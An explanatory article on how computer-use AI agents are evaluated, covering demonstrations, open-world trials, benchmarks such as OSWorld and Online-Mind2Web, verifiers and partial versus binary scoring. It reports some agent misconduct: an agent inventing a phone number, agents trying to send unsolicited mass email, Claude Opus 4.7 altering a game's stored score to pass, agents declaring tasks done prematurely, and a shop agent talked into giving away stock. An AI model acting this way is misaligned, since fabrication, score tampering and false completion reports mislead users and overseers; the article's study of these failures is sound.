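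In February 2025, Anthropic began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing the video game Pokémon Red, so it could not choose which attempts the public saw. Kapoor and colleagues include the stream in a survey of ten such efforts. Claude navigated menus, battled other trainers and made progress in the story, and an edited video of those moments would have looked impressive. But the live stream also showed Claude stuck in one cave for about 80 hours, more than three times as long as most children need for the entire game.

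The group AI Digest has run a broader experiment, AI Village, since April 2025. Several agents, each with a computer, share a group chat and work on goals such as raising money for charity or organising an event. According to the same survey, the agents invented facts, got stuck in unproductive loops and had so much trouble with graphical interfaces that they couldn't finish some basic tasks. At one point they tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Agents from late 2025 did noticeably better. Because the project runs for months, followers see the dull stretches as well as the achievements.

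Outsiders tend to look for failures that a developer wouldn't think of. In 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude manage a small shop in Anthropic's office. The shop lost money at first but began making a weekly profit in a second phase with newer models. Yet in an exercise to test the agent's defences, staff of *The Wall Street Journal* talked it into giving away stock. Someone who saw only a sales chart would have thought that the developers had fixed the main problems.

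### One long task, studied closely

Kapoor and colleagues call trials like these open-world evaluations. Researchers give an agent one or a few long, messy tasks, usually in a real setting. People may step in when something incidental blocks the agent, and the main result is a close reading of the logs instead of a score. The category is loose enough to include the Pokémon stream, although the game is a closed environment.

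The argument for such trials is that benchmarks can overstate or understate an agent's ability. A task specified precisely enough to score automatically is also specified precisely enough to train on, so a high score may overstate what an agent can do elsewhere. A low score may understate its ability, because a capable agent can fail when it meets a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block bots, or when a site limits its requests. A researcher watching a single run can step in to help, but nobody can do that by hand for each of several hundred benchmark runs.

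Kapoor and colleagues also want to know the most an agent can achieve with a generous budget. A task that agents can manage only in favourable conditions may soon become routine, so even one success at a low success rate is a useful warning that gives institutions time to prepare. The team told Apple about its App Store result four weeks before making it public, because cheap, automated submissions could become a spam problem.

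The App Store trial turned up several things a benchmark would have missed. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in an open-source harness called OpenClaw, used the command line and the browser. When a command hung because macOS was waiting for someone to approve a dialog box, the agent took a screenshot and clicked the button. Apple approved the app ten days after submission. People had to intervene five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a crash in the harness and once because the agent couldn't find login details it already had.

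When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up, although it had asked for help with the login details. The researchers found this in the logs. They had told the agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, and they suspect that this encouraged it to invent the number. A benchmark that checked only whether the app appeared in the store would have missed the invented number and recorded a success, or might have recorded a failure if no one had been on hand to restart the harness after the crash.

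They also found that the app's sound switch does nothing and that the picture the agent made for the store page has visible formatting errors. About $975 of the roughly $1,000 cost went on checking whether Apple had finished its review. Partway through, the agent reorganised those checks without prompting and cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Anyone considering such an agent for real work would want to know about the invented number and the cost as well as the approval.

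The weakness of this approach is its small sample. One success in one attempt is consistent with a true success rate as low as 2.5% at the 95% confidence level. Trying two agents once each isn't enough to rank them, because results may vary more between runs than between agents. Runs are also hard to repeat exactly when the websites involved keep changing. Kapoor and colleagues accept these limits and recommend reporting success rates for a given budget, or pass@k, where researchers can afford it.

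Human help makes the result harder to state. The team classed the harness crash as an infrastructure fault, which it acknowledges was a judgement call. Under a rule that counts any rescue as a failure, the agent would have failed its only attempt. Researchers may also miss things when they read the logs, because the logs of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process).

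Selection can also happen at publication. Often only the people who ran an open-world evaluation report on it, and a company could run ten and publish the one that went well. An evaluation that would have gone unpublished if the agent had failed is still a demonstration, though a better documented one. Announcing the task beforehand or publishing every trial in a series would largely prevent this. Kapoor and colleagues plan to run their evaluations regularly, which at least makes missing failures easier to notice.

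### Whether computer use is solved

Two posts from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about how good the agents had become, and relied on different kinds of evidence. Furze (2026), an author and consultant who writes about AI in education, wrote in *Computer Using AI is Solved* on 6 September, three days after the Astra launch, that computer use had "for the most part, been solved". The post cites the releases of Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and draws on personal use, including regularly using Claude's browser extension to manage a website, update course materials and handle business administration. The blog post *On Computer Use* (2026), from two weeks before the Astra launch, describes similar habits. While driving, its author asks an agent called Jeff whether a tour still has places.

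As evidence, personal use has advantages over a launch video. The user needs the tasks done, faces them repeatedly, and loses time when the agent fails. Someone who keeps giving an agent the same work for months has good evidence that it is dependable enough for that work.

But regular users also learn to avoid tasks the agent handles badly, and they correct small slips without recording them, so their impression of its success rate drifts upward. Furze gives no count of failures. The post supports the dependability claim for a practised user's routine jobs, but "solved" also covers people with other software and less patience, who could have a very different experience.

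Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) had argued the opposite in July, mainly from benchmarks. The best model then had a binary completion rate of 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0, and the best result on another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, was 26.2%. Such scores count failures and come from tasks the agent's users didn't choose, so they are better evidence on the generality claim than anyone's daily routine. However, they apply only to the models and kinds of task tested.

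Steelman Labs also argues that agents often complete a task without operating the interface. When asked to book a hotel suite, GPT-5.5 read the website's code, found the internal address that accepts reservations and sent the booking there. It wrote a script to combine two images in the editing program GIMP. Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to play a game but tried to change the stored score.

The hotel guest would have a room either way and may not care how the agent booked it, but a false score would be worthless to the person who wanted the game played. In all three cases, though, a completed task would be poor evidence that the agent can work through a screen, which is the only way to use some software. The examples show that such shortcuts occur. Steelman Labs says they account for most of the tasks, but gives no count.

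The dispute is partly about different models. The July figures covered systems such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and stronger models came out before Furze wrote. In September OpenAI reported that Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, more than double the best result Steelman Labs had cited, although the test settings may have differed. OpenAI's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 can't be compared with the earlier 20.6%, because the newer figure is a partial score on a subset of the tasks.

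Newer results count against Steelman Labs' earlier claim that larger models and more tokens were a "dead end". On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right place to click in a screenshot, OpenAI reported 92.7% for Astra and 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, a test on still images can't measure reaction time, which was a large part of Steelman Labs' complaint.

The July post was soon out of date as a description of the best agents. But the September post went too far in using the word "solved", since one of the two models Furze had in mind scored 59.3% on hard computer tasks. Furze has good evidence for a smaller claim than the title makes, which is that agents had become useful for everyday office work.

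Steelman Labs also has a commercial interest in the answer because it is building a rival kind of agent, with a separate component for fast mouse and keyboard control. Its post ends with a video of its own model. The caption describes the model as acting in real time but doesn't give the number of attempts.

### What a demonstration should disclose

A few lines of text under a video would deal with most of these problems. Kapoor and colleagues already recommend that open-world evaluations report human interventions, logs and costs, and a demonstration can meet much the same standard. It should disclose:

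- who chose the task, and how many other tasks the presenter tried
- how many attempts the agent made, and how each one ended
- what people prepared beforehand, including accounts, open files and rehearsals
- the full instructions, with any hints that came later
- every human action during the run, and the reason for it
- any cuts, the playback speed and the length of the whole run
- the model, the harness, the tools available to the agent and the cost
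- how the presenter checked the result, any defects in it, and where to find the full log

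## Which tasks stand for computer use in general

Someone who films a demonstration picks one task, often already knowing that the agent can do it. Benchmark designers pick a few hundred, run the agent on all of them, and report the failures along with the successes. That is much better evidence, but a different choice of tasks could still have produced a very different score.

A benchmark's tasks are a sample, and its score describes the population of tasks they came from. Nobody has a register of the tasks people do on computers to draw from at random, as a pollster can from a register of voters. Designers instead collect the tasks they can find or think of and drop any they can't run on a test machine.

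Adding more tasks from the same sources doesn't make a benchmark representative of computer use in general. If OSWorld's tasks were a random sample from some population of tasks, an agent that scored 86% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 82% to 89% for its success rate in that population. Ten times as many tasks from the same sources would narrow the interval, but it would still describe the same population, which may not be the one a reader cares about.

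### From toy pages to whole desktops

Early benchmarks tested very little real computer use. MiniWoB, from 2017, consists of toy web pages, each with one small task such as pressing a named button or picking a date. The extended version, MiniWoB++, has 125 such tasks, according to a comparison in *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Researchers could easily reset and score these pages, but an agent that handled them all might still fail to navigate a real online shop.

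Mind2Web (2023) took 2,350 tasks from real websites but used saved copies of the pages, so an agent could only follow the recorded path. WebArena (2023) let agents explore working versions of a few kinds of site, such as a shop and a discussion forum, which its designers hosted themselves. It had 812 tasks made from 241 templates. The number of sites stayed small because modern websites are hard to copy.

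WebVoyager (2024) sent agents to 15 live websites, which are more realistic but can change from day to day. All of these benchmarks kept the agent inside a web browser. OSWorld, released in April 2024, gave it a complete desktop with files, settings and several programs. Some of its tasks use more than one program.

### What OSWorld samples

Nine students who co-wrote the OSWorld paper spent about 1,800 hours over three months making its 369 tasks. They searched official guides, video tips, how-to sites, question-and-answer forums and online courses for examples that were popular, helpful and varied, judging partly by views and votes. They found too few examples that combined several programs, so they made up many of those themselves. Of the 369 tasks, 84 came from existing benchmarks and 30 are deliberately impossible, usually because the user wants a feature that doesn't exist, and the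 agent has to recognise this. Most evaluations leave out eight tasks that involve Google Drive.

The tasks run on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. They use the Chrome browser, the Thunderbird email program, the VLC media player, the code editor VS Code, the image editor GIMP, the LibreOffice programs for documents, spreadsheets and presentations, and basic tools such as the file manager. Xie and colleagues favoured open-source programs partly because they make it easier to set up tasks and check the results. Many tasks start in the middle of some work, with a file already open, because people often want help at that point.

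These sources probably give OSWorld too many unfamiliar one-off operations and too few everyday ones, because people look for tutorials and post questions when they don't know how to do something, not when they are answering routine email. Even so, Epoch AI found the tasks representative of practical work, though most were simple and formed only part of a larger activity. About 12% need more than 20 actions and 5% more than 50. One of the longest, marking a set of multiple-choice exams and entering the results in a spreadsheet, takes 104 actions.

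Linux is also an unusual choice for a test of everyday computing. *Windows Agent Arena* (2024), which extends the OSWorld framework to Windows, puts Windows' share of the market at 73%. Epoch AI doubts that the choice of Linux matters much, because developers probably train their models on the more popular systems too, and there is some evidence that training on one system helps on another. If anything, a Linux score may understate what an agent can do on Windows.

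The human baseline needs more careful interpretation than it usually gets. Xie and colleagues gave the tasks to computer science students who had basic computer skills but hadn't used these programs or seen the tasks before. The students completed 72.36% of them, with a median time of 112 seconds. Under the same conditions, people completed 88% of 100 WebArena tasks, with a median time of 35 seconds.

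An agent that scores above 72% has therefore beaten newcomers at short tasks. Someone who edits photographs in GIMP every day would surely do better on the GIMP tasks than these students did. Epoch AI assumes that the students failed for several reasons, including unclear instructions, low motivation and broken tasks. The benchmark's designers have since repaired some of the broken tasks, so the students might score higher today, and an agent's current margin above 72% should not be treated as a measure of superhuman ability.

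The students also scored between 70% and 75% in every category of software, so their average was a fair guide to how they would do in any one category. Agents' results in 2024 varied far more. GPT-4, working from a text description of the screen, completed 26.5% of the tasks in GIMP and VS Code but only 3.6% of those in office programs, so its average depended heavily on how many tasks of each kind the designers had included.

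### Tasks that a script can do

Steelman Labs claimed that agents complete most tasks without really operating the interface, but gave no count. Epoch AI went through OSWorld by hand and counted the tasks where this is possible. About 15% need only a terminal, the window for typing commands. In one, the user asks for help closing a frozen word processor from the command line.

In a further 30% of tasks, the designers expected the agent to use menus and a mouse, but a script can replace much of that work. In one task, the user wants each empty cell in a block of a spreadsheet filled with the value from the cell above it. The agent has to look at the screen to see which spreadsheet is open, but can then fill the cells with a few lines of Python. Agents with tools for running code scored considerably higher on the official leaderboard than those limited to the interface. Claude Sonnet 4 downloaded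 Python packages for handling spreadsheets when its harness had no code tool.

An agent that completed all of the 45% of tasks in these two groups and only half of the rest would score 72.5%, about the same as the students, while failing half the tasks that really depend on the screen. The best scores were close to 70% when Epoch AI wrote its review. An agent with a score of 70% could have completed as few as about 45% of the remaining tasks, because 45 of its 70 points could come from tasks open to scripting.

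Newer scores look better by the same arithmetic. Claude Fable 5 completed 86% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, so even if it succeeded on every task in the first two groups, it must also have completed about three-quarters of the others. The exact figure depends on Epoch AI's classification, and an agent may have found shortcuts that the reviewers didn't think of. Still, the objection that OSWorld mainly tests scripting, which was serious in 2025, is weak against the best scores of 2026.

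Whether scripting is a fault depends on what the reader wants to know, as it did when GPT-5.5 booked a hotel suite through the website's code. Typing commands is part of using a computer, so a broad test ought to include it. But success on the spreadsheet task is poor evidence that an agent could use a clinic's booking system that has no command line and no file a script can edit. OSWorld could report results for scriptable tasks separately from the rest, which would serve both kinds of reader.

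### Web agents on a new set of websites

By early 2025, the developers of OpenAI's Operator and of Browser Use, an open-source agent, had each reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) suspected that the tasks were too easy. They built a deliberately crude agent that searched Google, opened one of the results and looked for the answer there. It never filled in a form or used a menu on the site, but it completed 51% of 100 tasks sampled from WebVoyager.

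A language model wrote many of WebVoyager's tasks after being given some examples. The tasks covered only 15 websites, and many needed little navigation. Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web to replace WebVoyager, starting from the older Mind2Web, whose tasks came from crowd workers. They checked 650 of the Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated solutions. They kept 167, rewrote 24, took 34 from a related benchmark and wrote 75 for popular websites, for a total of 300 tasks on 136 live sites. They left out sites with strong bot protection, which a real user's agent would sometimes have to face.

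The researchers then tested six agents, starting each run on the right website and telling the agents not to use Google. At least two people judged each run, and a third settled any disagreement. Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 56.3%. The other four completed between 28.0% and 30.7%. Among these, Browser Use completed 30.0%, slightly less than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024.

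The fall from 90% to 30% cannot be attributed entirely to the choice of tasks, because the new test also banned Google and used human judges in place of an automatic one that had often accepted an agent's false report of success. The crude search agent provides a better comparison because it used Google on both benchmarks. Its success rate fell from 51% on WebVoyager to 22% on a sample from Online-Mind2Web. With 100 tasks from each benchmark, the 29-point difference has a margin of error of about 13 points, but it is clearly more than chance.

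Results also varied widely within the new benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 90.4% of the easy tasks, which a person could do in at most five steps. The six agents' average success rate fell by about 32 percentage points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15 from medium to hard ones. If the benchmark had included only its 83 easy tasks, Claude would have scored about as well as the agents that had seemed impressive on WebVoyager. The harder tasks often required an exact price range or date, and wrong filtering or sorting accounted for 57.7% of Operator's errors.

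Later in 2025, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reported results on the same 300 tasks for 12 models in two harnesses. The best combination, GPT-5 with SeeAct, reached 42.3%. Operator scored higher, but in a different harness, so the gap doesn't show that newer models were worse at using websites.

### From two minutes to an hour and a half

Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of OSWorld-Verified but only 20.6% of the 108 much longer workflows that the laboratory behind OSWorld later tested it on, so the higher score is weak evidence that desktop work is almost solved. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the median workflow takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. This estimate is based on time ranges that two annotators gave for each task, so it is less exact than the two minutes for OSWorld, which came from timing students.

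The designers accepted a workflow only if its difficulty came from steps that depended on one another, not from repeating a simple edit a hundred times. They built 31 websites, including stand-ins for email, banking and team chat, and added specialised programs for engineering drawings, music and medical images. In some tasks new messages arrive while the agent is working, and in others the agent must ask a simulated user a question.

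Real professional workflows are hard to collect, because companies rarely publish them and the files are often confidential. About 90% of the final tasks came from a small group of annotators whom the laboratory had trained. They watched tutorials, read manuals and practised with the software, then wrote tasks based on online discussions and their own work experience. A second annotator checked each proposal. The team also interviewed professionals, but this was expensive, and questionnaires produced few usable tasks. Language models generated many ideas, but these tended to combine unrelated operations or rely on unrealistic files.

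The benchmark is therefore a sample of professional work as trained researchers understand it. An annotator who learned accounting software from videos could easily miss habits common among accountants. Yuan and colleagues took care to use realistic documents, and they acknowledge that some occupations are underrepresented. Research, education and creative production together make up over 40% of the tasks.

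#### An expense claim in 493 steps

One task is to submit a travel expense claim after a conference and a talk at Stanford University. The user says the receipts are in the inbox, the charges should match the bank account, and an earlier claim contains the necessary personal details. A reimbursement policy is already open on screen.

In the run that Yuan and colleagues describe, the agent first read the policy to find the account code for each kind of expense. It then went through the inbox for the conference registration, the flights and two rented apartments. One apartment receipt listed the nightly rate, a service fee and taxes separately, and the agent had to pick out the total of $2,353.99. It took the employee number and cost centre from the earlier claim, the only place on the computer where they appeared.

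The agent checked the travel charges against the bank account, wrote a short Python script to assemble three supporting documents, filled in five lines of expenses and submitted the claim. The run took 493 of the 500 steps allowed. The claim received a reference number, and a video of the final minute would have shown a successful submission. But the agent had made mistakes with the location for the daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments. The run received a partial score of 0.76 and counted as a failure in the binary completion rate.

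#### What the agents got wrong

The agents could usually click the right button or write working code, but most failures came from losing track of requirements over hundreds of steps. In one task, an accountant has to fill in a purchase order while the manager keeps sending corrections, one of which doubles the hardware budget from $1,000 to $2,000. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying code and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one of the approvals.

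GPT-5.5 worked mainly through code, file edits or direct commands to a program in 77 of its 108 runs, while Opus 4.7 did so in only 15 of its runs. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify the runs and had people check its labels. According to these labels, each model stopped too early or declared the job done with important work remaining in about 80% of its runs. Agents spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from errors and repairing them.

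Task length is only a partial explanation for the low scores. None of the four models in that analysis completed any task longer than about 2.7 hours, but even on the 25 tasks that should take a person less than 45 minutes, the best result was 24%. Some short tasks are hard for reasons that a person would hardly notice. In a hotel booking, for example, an advertisement drifts across the page, and its close button has moved by the time the agent clicks. Stricter scoring also contributes to the gap with OSWorld, because the agent has to pass every checkpoint, and there are about 27 per task on average.

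The designers also looked for difficulties that earlier benchmarks had missed. Some of these, like the drifting advertisement, are especially hard for agents that work from still images. The low score is partly a result of that choice. It shows that the models of June 2026 had serious weaknesses, but not that they would fail four in five of the jobs in an ordinary office. The 20.6% score is also uncertain because the benchmark has only 108 tasks. If the tasks were a random sample, the uncertainty range would be about 14% to 29%.

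#### Which score is right

Both scores for Claude Opus 4.8 can be accurate because they measure performance on different populations of tasks. Combining them requires deciding how much each kind of task should count.

Suppose an office worker does nine two-minute tasks for every one that takes 96 minutes, and that a model succeeds on 83.5% of the short tasks and 20.6% of the long ones. If every task counts equally, its success rate is 77%. If each task counts in proportion to the time it takes a person, the rate is about 31%, because the long tasks take up most of the day. The first figure is more useful to someone who wants help with small chores, and the second to an employer who hopes to save hours of paid work.

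### Tasks from users and tasks from occupations

Researchers can have people type in their own tasks instead of guessing what they want from an agent. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this on rented cloud computers. A user chose Windows or Ubuntu, opened some files or websites, and wrote an instruction. Two anonymous agents then attempted the task on identical machines. The user watched recordings of both attempts, marked each as correct or not, and voted for the better one.

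The researchers kept 2,201 votes on 12 agents, from a platform with 1,058 users. The instructions averaged about 17 words and were more ambiguous than those in older benchmarks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 52.3% of its tasks right and Operator got 37.4%, but Operator had led by five points on Online-Mind2Web.

Wang and colleagues also divided 1,000 of the submitted tasks into those that resembled OSWorld's and those that didn't. The agents ranked differently in the two groups, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet led in both. The platform and the method of judging were the same for both groups, so this is good evidence that the choice of tasks affects rankings as well as scores.

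CoAct-1, an agent that could write code and call other software tools, had a reported score of 60.1% on OSWorld-Verified. In the arena it got 41.8% right, based on fairly few votes. It did well on technical tasks such as fixing code, but on general ones it often used a tool when clicking would have worked better. That fits the worry that an unusually large share of OSWorld tasks reward scripting.

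The arena's tasks are less natural than they first appear. Of the 1,058 users, 821 were paid crowd workers who had to think of something for an agent to do. The researchers selected those workers for their experience with AI chatbots and removed submissions that didn't suit a graphical interface. Users were also on a borrowed machine. They could upload a file, but few would connect their real bank account or hand over a project already months old, so the arena provides little evidence about tasks of either kind.

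Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything*, started from the economy instead. They estimated how much of the United States' output each of about 900 occupations accounts for, and then how much of that passes through each program:

value of a program = sum over occupations of (occupation's output × share of work done on computers × share of that work in the program's category × program's share of the category)

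For an accountant, the category might be spreadsheets and the program Excel. The figures for occupations came from official statistics, and a language model with web search estimated the last two shares. The researchers chose 200 programs, partly for their economic value and partly to cover all 22 major groups of occupations. By their conservative count, OSWorld covers three of those groups.

AI agents then installed the programs, loaded them with data and wrote a few tasks for each. A cheaper model used these tasks as examples to write many more. The resulting collection, CUA-World, has over 10,000 tasks in fields from astronomy to business accounting. Gemini 3 Flash completed 22.6% of the tasks in its test set.

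The collection represents occupations far better than it represents the software they use. Only about 3,400 of the roughly 16,600 programs in the original catalogue could run on an isolated test machine. The rest needed a paid licence, an online account or special equipment, or had no graphical interface. Where possible, Aggarwal and colleagues substituted a similar program that met the conditions. The sample therefore still largely excludes companies that run on licensed software with their own settings and years of data. It also largely excludes what people do on computers outside work. AI models wrote the tasks, so the work within these real occupations is partly invented.

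A harder set, CUA-World-Long, has one task for each of the 200 programs. To make it, the researchers ran a strong agent on existing tasks, had another AI model study the agent's failures, and used the findings to design harder tasks. This is the opposite of how a presenter prepares a demonstration, which is by looking for tasks that work. GPT-5.4 completed 27.5% of the tasks with up to 2,000 steps and no limit on cost, and 3.0% with at most 500 steps and $5 per task. These results are useful for finding weaknesses and comparing models, but not for estimating how often an agent would succeed in ordinary work.

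The same project also tested how far skill extends to software outside a sample. Aggarwal and colleagues trained a small model on tasks from a quarter or a half of the 200 programs, and compared it with one trained on all of them. The first model gained 65% to 87% of the improvement from full training on the programs it had trained on, but only 22% to 27% on the others. Training on as many as a hundred other programs thus helped this model much less than training that included the program it had to use, though larger models may carry their skills over better.

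## How a benchmark decides that a task was done

The 493-step expense claim looked like a success in its final minute, but OSWorld 2.0 scored it as a failure. A benchmark needs a rule that works for every run, whereas a viewer can judge by eye. The verifier is the program, model or person that applies the rule.

Verifiers make two kinds of mistake. They reject tasks that the agent completed (false failures) and accept tasks that it didn't complete (false successes). Readers can't tell from the score alone how many of each it includes.

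### Four ways to check a result

The oldest method compares the agent's actions with a reference trajectory, a recording of someone doing the task correctly. This takes few resources and works on saved web pages. But most computer tasks have several good solutions. In the slides job, an agent that used a right-click menu where the recording used the Slide menu would fail, even though the presentation would end up the same. *OSUniverse* (2025) cites a GPT-4 agent that completed 48.8% of a set of live web tasks, but only 23.1% when every intermediate step had to be correct. The difference may include mistakes the agent later fixed as well as harmless detours.

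A final-state check evaluates the result, regardless of the steps the agent took. When the agent stops, a script checks the machine for the right files, settings or records. For the slides job, it could test whether the presentation has two more slides that match the originals. An agent can pass using a method the designers didn't anticipate, but only if it produces a result they allowed for.

Some results are hard to test with a script, such as whether an email is polite or an edited photograph looks right. A language model can judge these from the instruction, the screenshots and sometimes the agent's actions. But it can mark a failed task as done because the agent reported success, as the automatic judge on WebVoyager often did.

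People are the standard against which researchers test the other methods. They are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another.

| Verifier | What it examines | Typical false failure | Typical false success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference trajectory | the agent's actions | a different route to the right result | the right clicks on a page that responded differently |
| Final-state check | files, settings and records after the run | a correct result in an unforeseen form | a result that breaks a condition the script doesn't test |
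| Model | screenshots, actions and the agent's report | a correct result that the screenshots don't show | a confident but false report |
| Person | usually the same evidence as a model | a reasonable reading of the task that the reviewer doesn't share | a small error in a long run |

### A spreadsheet at 260%

OSWorld uses final-state checks. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), each of its tasks consists of an instruction, a snapshot of a virtual machine, and a script that inspects the machine afterwards and returns a score.

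Epoch AI describes an OSWorld task in which the user complains that a spreadsheet's cells are so big that it's hard to click the right one, and asks the agent to zoom out a little. The snapshot opens the spreadsheet at 260% of normal size. The agent adjusts the zoom and reports that it has finished. As Xie and colleagues explain, OSWorld then does any post-processing the task requires, retrieves the files or information it needs from the machine, and runs the evaluation function. For this task, the function tests only whether the zoom level has gone down.

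An agent that chooses 120% rightly passes, but so does one that clicks the wrong part of the zoom bar and shrinks the sheet to a useless 10%. The designers could have set a lower limit, but they would have had to decide exactly how much "a little" is.

An evaluation function can fail an agent that did everything the user asked. In one car-rental task, the user wants to see cars available at Boston's Logan airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month, sorted by number of seats. The function also requires the time to be noon on both dates, which the user never mentioned, so an agent that picks 10 a.m. fails.

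Sometimes the stored answer is wrong. In one task, the agent must fill the gaps in a table with the average and then find the median price. Epoch AI calculated 25.27, but the answer key has 24.93, so an agent that calculates correctly fails. In another task, the user asks what to do about a browser that always opens an unwanted site. The natural reply is advice, but the verifier checks whether the agent changed the machine. Epoch AI's two reviewers also disagreed about whether a request to align a text box was too ambiguous to be fair.

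Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of OSWorld's tasks have serious errors, which it considers a normal rate for AI benchmarks. It reviewed the benchmark after XLANG Lab, the group behind OSWorld, had fixed more than 300 issues in July 2025.

An error rate of 10% matters more as scores rise. Claude Fable 5 scored 86% on OSWorld-Verified. If a tenth of the tasks are still faulty and the agent failed all of them, it completed about 96% of the sound tasks. If it passed all the faulty ones, it completed about 84%. Faulty tasks could therefore explain differences of a few points between leading models.

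### An audit of recorded failures

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) counted false failures among 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two models from different companies labelled every run independently, using the agent's reasoning, its actions and the screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models disagreed.

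The benchmarks wrongly scored 23 of the 150 failures, or 15.3%, with an uncertainty range of about 10% to 22%. In 16 of these, the agent had completed the task but the verifier rejected the result. In the other seven, the task was broken, so no agent could have completed it.

| Benchmark | Failures audited | Completed but rejected | Broken task | Wrongly scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
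| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena (web tasks that depend on images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena (business software) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench (questions about the open web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| All five | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

WebArena's scoring marked an agent's answer as a failure even though it correctly listed the five single-book recommendations in a forum's top ten posts. On AssistantBench, an agent searching for somewhere to eat got a search-engine error and then a CAPTCHA. One OSWorld task called for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data.

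Only the 16 rejected results are hidden successes. If the same proportion held for an agent with a reported score of 40%, its true score would be about 46%. But the proportion will probably change as agents improve. If five of every 100 tasks were always wrongly marked as failures, they would make up 8% of the failures for an agent with 60 reported failures, but 36% for one with 14. The 15.3% found for the agents in the audit could therefore be too low for the best current agents.

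The labels are uncertain too. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, one of the models judged that 7.7% had the wrong score, while one group of people judged that 20.2% did. These runs were chosen to be difficult, so disagreement on ordinary runs should be lower. Without screenshots, one model found 8 false failures instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10. Outsiders will therefore miss many of a benchmark's mistakes if it publishes scores without screenshots.

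The audit covered only runs recorded as failures, so it could not reveal false successes. A verifier that accepted every run would leave no failures to check, and the audit would find no errors in it. WorkArena's clean record is therefore compatible with either an accurate verifier or a lenient one. The true rate of false failures could also be as high as about 14%, even though the audit found none in 24 runs. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that recorded successes still need to be audited.

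Benchmarks sometimes record false successes. Simular's *Sai tops OSWorld 2.1, beating GPT and Opus with lower costs* (2026), which announces the company's results for its agent Sai, describes an OSWorld 2.0 task in which an agent must reach a target score in a browser game about a running dinosaur. Claude Opus 4.7 used the browser's developer tools to change the score, much as it tried to do in the game Steelman Labs described, and an earlier version of the verifier passed the run.

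The current version gives zero to any run that uses those tools. This closes the loophole, but presumably also fails an agent that opened the tools only to read the page. Sai wrote a program that monitored the screen and jumped at the right moments, and it scored 768. The verifier accepts this, although some readers might not call it playing the game.

More generally, researchers have obtained high scores on agent benchmarks without doing the tasks.

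### Whole tasks and partial credit

Even with a perfect verifier, benchmark designers must choose how to score a task that the agent nearly finished. Binary completion counts only tasks in which the agent met every requirement. A partial score gives credit for each checkpoint the agent reached, even if it didn't finish the task.

Suppose two agents each attempt four errands, and each errand has ten checkpoints of equal weight.

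| Errand | Checkpoints met by agent A | Checkpoints met by agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Book a train | 10 | 10 |
| Order printer paper | 9 | 10 |
| Renew a library card | 9 | 8 |
| Send a complaint | 0 | 0 |
| **Partial score** | **70%** | **70%** |
| **Binary completion** | **25%** | **50%** |

Agents A and B both have a partial score of 70%, but B finished twice as many errands as A. Agent A may have ordered the right paper to the wrong address, in which case it misses one checkpoint out of ten and the user gets no paper.

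A partial score is easily mistaken for a completion rate. In August 2026 Simular reported that Sai had a partial score of 73.0% and a binary completion rate of 28.25% on OSWorld 2.0. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, called the 73% a success rate and concluded that agents could handle roughly three-quarters of such tasks without human intervention. Cross also treated the remaining 27% as the failure rate, but it is the average share of credit that Sai missed. Sai failed to finish about 72% of the tasks.

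Simular's announcement opens by calling 73% a "success rate", as Cross does, and gives the binary figure only further down, under a chart. Cross also mentions that an earlier Simular agent scored 72.6% on the original OSWorld, just above the human baseline of 72.36%. Both of those scores count whole tasks, so they don't measure the same thing as the 73%.

The two measures together reveal something that neither does alone. If b is the binary completion rate and u is the average share of credit on unfinished tasks, then

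partial score = b + (1 − b) × u

For Sai, u is about 0.62, meaning that it earned an average of 62% of the credit on the tasks it didn't finish, so it had usually done much of the work. An employer who can quickly find and fix what's missing might value that. But the score doesn't measure how long the fix takes, and someone would first have to find out which tasks need it.

The choice of measure can also change the ranking. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that, in its own tests, GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 49.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 had 48.9% when both could take several actions per step. Yet Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 only 13.0%. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, ranks agents by partial score because the low completion rates separate them poorly, while Epoch AI charts completion rates. Partial scores are better for measuring progress among agents that rarely finish,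 and completion rates are better for judging whether an agent can do a job unaided.

Scores have risen since August. In October, Simular reported 77.3% partial and 41.7% binary on a newer release of the benchmark. Claude Opus 5 ranks first on *OSWorld 2.0*, the leaderboard published by Snorkel AI, a partner in the project, with 77.67% partial and 44.33% binary, which means it left more than half of the tasks unfinished.

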